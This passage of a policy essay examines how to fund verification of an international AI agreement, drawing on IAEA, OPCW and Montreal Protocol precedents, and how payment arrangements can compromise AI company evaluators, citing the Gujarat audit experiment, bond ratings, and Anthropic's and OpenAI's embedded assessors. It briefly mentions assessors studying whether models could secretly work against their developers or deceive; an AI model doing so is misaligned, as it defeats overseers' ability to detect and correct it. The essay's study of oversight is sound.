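A poor state hosting a data centre could cause similar delays if it had to supply escorts, secure roads and reliable power for the monitor's equipment. Monitoring might then be weakest in the poorest countries, and companies that wanted to hide a training run could choose sites there.

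### Charging by national income

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. This work is known as safeguards. The agency's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). Verification gets €171.4 million of that, or 39% of the operational budget.

The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) explains how the agency derives its scale from the UN's. The agency raises the largest payer's rate from 22% to 25%, leaves the 21 smallest payers at 0.001%, and multiplies everyone else's rate by about 0.96 so that the total comes to 100%. A state that pays 5% of the UN's budget therefore has a base rate of about 4.8% at the IAEA.

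The agency then divides its budget into safeguards, at about €172 million, and everything else. Every member pays its base rate for everything else. For safeguards, 122 members have had a discount, which the agency calls shielding, and 32 others pay more than their base rate to make up the difference. The remaining 26 pay their base rate.

The agency has been withdrawing the relief since 2006. It put the shielded members in four groups and set their rates to rise over 7, 12, 17 or 25 years. The first three groups now pay in full, and the last pays 88% of its base rate. A member of the last group with a base rate of 0.1% would pay about €152,000 for safeguards in 2026 instead of €172,000. The slow withdrawal let poorer states join while the charge was small and move to full payment over a generation.

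The IAEA doesn't charge its members according to how often it inspects them. The United States and China together owe about 45% of its budget, two former officials write in The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. Both are recognised nuclear powers, which accept some inspections voluntarily but don't have to place their whole nuclear programmes under safeguards, so they are mostly paying to check that other countries don't build bombs. Under an AI agreement, these two countries would be the largest payers and also have most of the sites to inspect. Either could then weaken the monitoring of its own data centres by paying late.

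About 800 IAEA inspectors carry out almost 3,000 field checks each year. Dividing the whole verification budget by that number gives a cost of roughly $65,000 per check. The thirty-site budget was based on $37.5 million a year for a resident team at each site, so occasional visits would be far cheaper. Nuclear inspectors can seal a container and come back months later, but a company can switch its chips from permitted to forbidden work within minutes, so occasional visits would have to rely on devices that kept recording between them.

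The organisation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also uses the adjusted UN scale, even though the treaty isn't in force. To detect explosions, it needs monitoring stations in locations determined by geography, including poor countries and remote islands. Under the treaty, the organisation pays to build and run most of them. A host can choose to pay for a station itself and deduct the cost from its dues. Recording devices at data centres could be funded the same way, with a common fund paying in poor countries and rich hosts paying directly in return for lower contributions.

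### Paying states to join

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Since the early 1990s, its richer members have paid into a fund that covers the agreed extra costs that developing countries face in giving up those chemicals. They promised a record $965 million for 2024–2026.

China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after its parties had agreed to create the fund. That fits the transfer example, in which B refuses until A covers part of its costs. However, the protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so the money was not their only reason to join. Most of the fund's money pays for replacing factory equipment, and only a small part pays for checking compliance. Under an AI pause, by contrast, a poor state might have few costs apart from hosting inspectors.

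The fund's executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority in each group, so neither donors nor recipients can decide alone how to spend the money.

### When the money doesn't arrive

The UN scale sets how much each state owes but doesn't ensure that it pays on time. In September 2023, the IAEA warned that it might have to stop work within a month because members owed it about €220 million, according to the Romanian report *AIEA și-ar putea întrerupe activitatea din cauza lipsei fondurilor*. The agency's head said it had last been in a similar position in 1995. Members responded in 2024, and the agency's finances recovered for a while.

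By November 2025 the IAEA was short of cash again. The European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025) notes that all EU members had paid in full. In May 2026, members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 dues, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026). In June the agency's head said that it could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members, including some with the largest dues, had not yet paid, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

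The chemical weapons inspectorate had a worse year, with about a quarter of its budget missing in November 2026. Its dues for the year were €80,016,754, according to OPCW (2025). An American weapons expert told Reuters that the United States owed €17 million and had paid 20% of it by October, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. If no more had arrived by November, the United States accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. The organisation's new head asked every division to pause operational activities, including deployments to Syria, from 1 December, according to *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*, a report from the Russian state news agency TASS.

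The inspectorate had already spent its reserve of €8 million, which would have covered about five weeks of its budgeted spending. The missing money would have covered about three months. An AI inspectorate that charged its largest member 25% of the thirty-site budget would need a reserve of about $1.1 billion to replace a year of that member's payments.

Penalties for late payment are weak. IAEA members lose their vote when they are more than two years in arrears, which has prevented very long defaults but has not made members pay on time. Two years would be much too long for an AI agreement with a 12-month response window. Negotiators could treat dues more than, say, three months late as a breach, as they might treat a refusal to admit inspectors. But legislatures pay late for many domestic reasons, so a missed payment is weak evidence that a state is cheating.

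Even members that pay on time can leave an inspectorate short of money by freezing its budget. The IAEA's members settled on zero nominal growth for 2026 and 2027, which means the budget doesn't rise with inflation. This cut €51 million from the two-year budget the agency had proposed. India complained in its *Agenda 10(e)* that a draft OPCW budget, drawn up under the same constraint, included only 210 industrial inspections for 2026 instead of the usual 241.

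Donors can then choose which of the unfunded work to pay for. The IAEA's regular budget does not cover €159.4 million of the operational work it planned for 2026, so the agency has to seek voluntary contributions. The former officials in The Korea Times warn that such money can give donors too much influence over the agency's priorities. They also describe the late payments by the United States and China as bullying. In an AI agreement, a donor might fund searches of its rival's territory generously and leave searches of its own to the regular budget.

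### What AI proposals provide

Proposals for AI agreements cover inspection methods in more detail than funding. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, part of a draft treaty against large-scale AI training, would give an international agency continuous access to declared clusters of chips. The agency could use inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and devices in the chips, and could re-run declared work at its own facility. It would also lead research into better methods. The parties "will support these efforts", and the draft leaves the details to an annex.

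The most expensive provision in the article may be the one that requires owners to switch off a group of chips if the agency decides it can't get enough assurance about them. At $2 per chip-hour, a site with 100,000 chips would lose about $1.75 billion a year, nearly twelve times the cost of monitoring it. The article provides no compensation, so the monitored party would bear the whole loss. Owners would have a strong reason to pay for better monitoring technology, but the agency would have less reason to hurry.

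*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. The agency would promote research, share the benefits of AI, and monitor how well countries supervised their own AI companies. Only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. States that accepted inspections would therefore be compensated partly in kind, through access to chips.

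Payment in compute may suit a poor state that wants a data centre. But it is dangerous for A to pay B this way, because more compute would help B catch up sooner and make more monitoring necessary.

If such an agency also copied the IAEA's budget, it could do little of the monitoring described so far. €171.4 million is about $195 million, enough to pay for one of the thirty sites and a third of another. Belfield expects frontier AI to remain limited to five to ten very large companies, and argues that complying with domestic rules would cost them a small fraction of what they spend on development. Both points suggest that the companies could pay for the monitoring.

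### A levy on AI investment

Governments could charge the companies a levy. The four large American technology companies planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, and a 0.1% levy on that would raise about $725 million. If only half of the investment goes to AI, a levy on that half would raise about $360 million.

The full $725 million is nearly four times what the IAEA spends on verification, but only 16% of the thirty-site budget. It would exactly cover the items in that budget that are hardest to assign to one state: $525 million for re-running work in jointly trusted data centres, $100 million for satellite images, analysis and management, and $100 million for development. A and B could then pay for inspectors and hosting themselves. The levy would have to be about 0.6% to cover the whole budget.

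This would charge the companies that create most of the risk, and they can easily pay. A poor host would owe nothing. The companies would probably pass some of the cost on to their customers, who also gain from a safer industry.

But a pause on frontier training might cause companies to invest much less, and a levy on investment would then raise less while inspectors still had as many chips to watch. An annual fee on each chip would bring in steadier revenue. Paying for the thirty sites, which hold 3 million chips, would take a fee of about $1,500 a chip, or 5% of the assumed purchase price. Spreading $725 million over all 20.2 million frontier chips in the world would come to about $36 each.

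The four companies are also all American. If the US Treasury collected the levy and passed it on, Congress could withhold it as easily as ordinary dues. If the companies paid the inspectorate directly, the money would be safer from Congress, but the inspectorate would depend on the firms it inspected. And unless China charged its own companies in the same way, American firms would be funding the inspection of both countries, which Congress might not accept.

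### Inspections that cost the asker nothing

When a common fund pays for inspections, states lose their main reason to request fewer. If a visit costs the fund $200,000, a state that contributes 25% of the budget pays $50,000 and a state that contributes 0.001% pays $2. A rival could then pay almost nothing to request a visit that makes the host lose $4.8 million of computing, and even honest members would request visits that weren't worth their full cost.

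One remedy is a quota on inspections. New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 a year. But as described earlier, a state can cheat more safely once its rival has used up its quota.

The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties instead penalise abusive requests for inspections. When a member requests a challenge inspection without good reason, the OPCW's executive council considers whether that member should bear some of the cost. The test-ban treaty's executive council can require a member that makes a frivolous or abusive request to pay for the preparations. Under these rules, a member that requests an inspection in good faith does not have to pay just because the inspection finds nothing.

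An AI agreement could require a state that requests a visit to deposit, say, $5 million, enough to cover the visit and a day's lost computing. If the council found the request abusive, the host would receive the deposit. Otherwise, the requesting state would get it back. A poor state might not have $5 million to tie up for months, so the deposit would have to depend on income, like the dues.

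## Who pays the evaluators of AI companies

States need a treaty to divide the cost of verification, but an AI company can choose and pay an outside assessor to check its safety work. The assessor knows it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Factories, bond issuers and listed companies have hired their own assessors on these terms for decades, so there is good evidence of what tends to happen.

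### Five kinds of influence

A company can have five kinds of influence over its assessor:

1. It pays the fee.
2. It chooses the assessor, so it can pick a lenient one.
3. It can end the contract or decline to renew it.
4. It controls what the assessor may publish.
5. It does other business with the assessor, which may be worth more than the fee.

Removing one of these leaves the others in place. For example, an assessor that takes no money still needs the company to give it access.

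Let V be the value to the assessor of everything the company could withhold after a bad report, and k the chance that the company would withhold it. Let r be the chance that someone exposes a falsely favourable report, and D the damage to the assessor if that happens. An assessor that cares only about its income reports honestly if

kV ≤ rD

Suppose that future contracts are worth $10 million to the assessor, that an unfavorable report has a 50% chance of losing them, and that being caught softening the report would cost the assessor $40 million. If the chance of being caught is 10%, reporting honestly costs $5 million on average and softening the report costs $4 million, so the assessor softens it. If the chance rose to 20%, the assessor would report honestly. It would also do so if the company had no say in its future work, because an unfavorable report would then not put the contracts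 at risk.

These remedies can fail if the assessor also sells other services to the company it assesses. If it stood to lose $100 million of consulting work, reporting honestly would cost it $55 million on average, more than it would lose by being dishonest even if exposure were certain. These numbers are illustrative, and many assessors care about more than income. But Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other services. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to keep a valuable client.

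### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement on 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to the new rules, while the others kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

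The new rules changed several things:

- A lottery assigned an auditor to each plant.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, set in advance.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings had been more accurate earned more.

The researchers also repeated measurements at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but the researchers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

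Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The improvement also appeared among auditors working under both sets of rules at once, so it didn't depend on finding more honest people. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. This is modest compared with the differences between plants, but the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

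The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the lottery, the central pool and the re-checks all started together. In the formula, the lottery and the pool lowered k while the re-checks raised r, and either might have been enough on its own. Extra pay for accuracy started a year later, when the auditors already had a year's experience of the other rules, so comparing the two years doesn't isolate its effect.

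Each part of the system for measuring smoke would be harder to copy in AI evaluation. A second team can repeat a measurement at a chimney and compare it with a legal limit. There is no such limit for judging whether a model would deceive its developer, and a second team would need the same access as the first assessor to repeat the judgment. A lottery also needs many qualified assessors, because with only three, a company would draw the same one again a third of the time.

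The Gujarat plants also cut pollution because a regulator that could punish them read the reports. Under the White House Accord, an assessor's report goes to a committee of the company's own board. More honest reports might therefore change less at an AI company than they did at the plants.

### Evidence from bond ratings

Bond ratings give a cleaner test of whether evaluations depend on who pays for them. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and the large American agencies originally sold their grades to investors. Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its grades were higher on average than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's switched, its grades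 rose to match Moody's.

A borrower that pays for a credit rating also has some choice over who supplies it. Becker and Milbourn's observational study, *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), followed the growth of a third agency, Fitch. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less informative about the risk of default. Having more AI evaluators could likewise make assessments more lenient and less informative if the evaluators competed for the favour of the companies they assess.

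After Enron collapsed, Congress let companies keep paying their own auditors but changed other rules governing the relationship. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, independent directors hire the auditor, and the auditor can't sell most kinds of consulting to the same client. The Act also created an oversight board, funded by a fee on listed companies, to inspect the auditors' work. AI companies could adopt similar rules before anyone creates a common fund.

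### Anthropic pays Accenture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to bring embedded evaluators into the company. Six days later, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would do some of this work through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Faculty will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

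Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, "given the importance and urgency of this work", according to CNBC (2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that funding should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. Until such funding exists, it plans to use different arrangements with different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

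The case for urgency is reasonable, because a pooled fund might take a year or more to negotiate and the company would have no evaluators in the meantime. But the argument weakens each year that nobody builds the fund, and a company that already has an evaluator it likes has less reason to help build it.

Accenture is large enough to lose Anthropic's evaluation fee without much trouble, but the other business between the two companies is a bigger concern. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and said that about 30,000 of the firm's staff would be trained on its Claude models. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude was unsafe, they would damage a product their colleagues sell to clients.

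Accenture made a similar deal with OpenAI a few days earlier (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025). The OpenAI deal makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic but gives it a larger stake in businesses adopting AI generally.

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on independence. They wrote that embedded evaluators should at a minimum not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have no other significant commercial business with them, and accept no reward that depends on their findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. The conditions still allow companies to pay evaluators, so an evaluator with a fixed fee and no other dealings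 with the company would meet them.

Anthropic later wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can meet this standard more easily than the one in the letter, because a firm can do a lot of business with Anthropic without depending on it.

### METR works without a fee

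METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, takes no payment for its reviews. NDTV reported in October that six METR employees now have desks and computers at Anthropic and can see roughly what the company's own risk assessment teams see. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

| | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic |
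|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Anthropic | Donors |
| Who chose the assessor | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Whose consent a renewal needs | Anthropic's | Anthropic's |
| Publication | More limited rights than METR | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Other business | Joint business group, large customer | Free access and use of models |

METR is funded by donations from individuals, foundations and public bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

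According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), AI companies have given METR access to models and free tokens (the units in which companies bill for using a model), which METR uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Access probably matters more than the tokens, because METR couldn't do this work without it. These benefits mean that V in the formula isn't zero for METR, though it is smaller than for a paid assessor.

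METR's record suggests that it can publish unwelcome findings anyway. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

But METR also holds back at times. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it tried to avoid inviting striking comparisons between the several companies it covered. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave the exercise silently and that it had refrained from making some unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR stood by its conclusions and asked for clearer disclosure standards in future assessments.

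### The November report

METR published a report on 5 November about how fast Anthropic is improving its models, after studying internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewing employees. It estimated that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Growth in training compute could not explain the speedup, and METR's best guess was that AI itself caused much of it. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

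Anthropic was weeks away from a planned stock-market listing, and a paid assessor might have softened METR's conclusion. But readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that conclusion. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR complained that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than METR considers ideal.

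Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were redacted because they are commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to speed up too, which would increase the risks that METR is worried about.

The second reason is serious, because if one company has found a way to double its pace, telling its rivals how would make any later agreement to slow down harder to reach. But the same redaction protects both the public and Anthropic's profits, and an outsider can't tell how much of it serves each purpose. A second assessor could read the full text and publish only whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions. This would serve some of the purpose of Gujarat's re-checks without giving rivals the redacted information.

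Redactions also weaken the assessor's incentive to be strict. Readers who can't see the evidence are less likely to notice that an assessor was too lenient, so r falls. METR's critical findings are reassuring about METR, but the same redactions would help a less scrupulous assessor avoid being caught.

The November review began before METR's embedded arrangement, and is separate from it.

### The dispute over publication

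Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had become more open.

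Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it had told evaluators it had already worked with that they control their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides build a working relationship. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

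Anthropic has since set out three levels of access:

- At the first level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is at this level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact, and the evaluators can publicly dispute the redactions.
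- At the third, which METR has, they get access like an employee's, with similar publication rights to the second.

New evaluators have an incentive to please a company that decides whether to expand their rights. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review, so SecureBio has something to gain from a smooth one. A company would avoid this problem if it promised to expand any evaluator's rights after a fixed number of reviews that someone outside the company judged competent.

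The companies also fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Reuters' sources described two possible safeguards. Employees could observe the evaluators at work, and evaluators embedded at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time. Observation could discourage staff from speaking freely. If the ban covered whole organisations rather than individuals, a small evaluator would depend on a single company for all its access. Anthropic also has reason to keep some information from the public because it could help malicious actors.

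### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's promise, including employee-like access. Later that month, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which gave companies time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

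Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviours such as deception. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for this work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so it is closer to consulting than to an audit.

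Public criticism has focused on access rather than fees. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it did not choose.

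Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only after OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, which is useful because it gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse.

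Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, the remaining staff have reason to be careful about what they tell assessors, and that limits what assessors can publish.

The engagements are also short. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the six-week pilot with another of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. A second METR assessment depends on agreement about its scope. An assessor that wants to return has to keep OpenAI willing to invite it, even if it is never paid.

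Mowshowitz calls the four assessments valuable but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such checks would be the main task in verifying an agreement to slow AI development. The assessors also study mostly different questions, so they will seldom be able to correct one another.

### Comparing ways to fund evaluators

| Who funds the work | Who could put pressure on the assessor | Money available | Speed |
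|---|---|---|---|
| The company | The company, at each renewal | Anthropic expects to invest at least $200 million a year | Days or weeks |
| Philanthropy | Donors, and the company through access | METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months | Already in use |
| A pooled levy | The companies, if they control the fund | $180–360 million a year at 0.05% of investment | Needs an agreement among rivals |
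| Government | Politicians, through the budget | Whatever the legislature approves | Usually slow |
| Licensed private verifiers | Depends on who pays and chooses them | Mostly fees, if developers hire them | Needs laws and licensing rules |

Philanthropic funding has grown quickly. In August 2026, METR announced commitments worth about five times the $13.6 million in contributions it received in all of 2024. But it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and a team of six at each of the six companies that signed the accord would take 36 people, most of the organisation. At an assumed $500,000 each, they would cost $18 million a year. METR can afford that for now, but finding enough qualified people would be harder.

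Staff shortages already affect the quality of the work. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgment than human researchers.

Donors can also have interests of their own, as in the case of the Redwood funder whose future money depends on AI companies' listings.

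### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They estimate this would cost a leading company $10–50 million a year, about as much as a large listed company pays for its financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and set standards for assessors, who would move on from each company after a fixed period.

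A 0.05% levy on the four large technology companies' planned investment for 2026 would raise about $360 million, or half that if only half of the investment is for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so a levy on capital spending alone would undercharge two of the companies that most need evaluating. The levy would have to cover spending on rented computing too.

Koivula and Tlaie compare the proposed fund to the German inspection associations known as TÜV, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs jointly organised boiler inspections after a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865. Boiler owners had good reason to pay because an explosion was most likely to damage their own factories. An AI accident may mostly harm people outside the company, so a voluntary fund would suffer from free-riding, as other shared monitoring does. A law could make contributions compulsory.

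Bank supervision suggests that control over the choice of assessor can matter more than the source of the money. Anthropic's leaders have compared their embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. In the United States, national banks pay for their own supervision through fees to a government agency, but the agency sends the examiners, and a bank can't edit their findings. However, a bank could switch regulators by changing its charter. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which also relied on fees from the firms it supervised and so gained from attracting them. Congress voted to abolish that office in 2010. If AI companies could choose among several funds, the funds might also compete to attract them.

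### Licensed verifiers and the new laws

Fathom, an American policy nonprofit, proposed in 2025 that governments license private verifiers to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that evaluators without government oversight could depend on the large laboratories for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep them happy.

In July 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress, with licensed verifiers as a central provision. Fathom helped draft the bill, and OpenAI supports the verifier provision. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed both California bills.

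A licence or a registry determines who may do the work, but it doesn't by itself change who pays. If developers can hire any verifier on the list, they can still look for the most lenient one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission began officially recognising credit rating agencies in 1975, and the agencies went on charging the issuers they rated. In 2006 Moody's gave its highest grade to thousands of mortgage securities, and the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that 83% of them were later downgraded. Poor statistical models also contributed to the failure, but official recognition did not prevent it.

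A licensing agency could do better if it also assigned verifiers to developers and collected the verifiers' fees, as the Gujarat regulator did with its lottery and central pool. Developers could still pay the full cost. The agency would need staff with enough access to repeat some of the verifiers' tests, and the power to withdraw a licence when the results didn't match.
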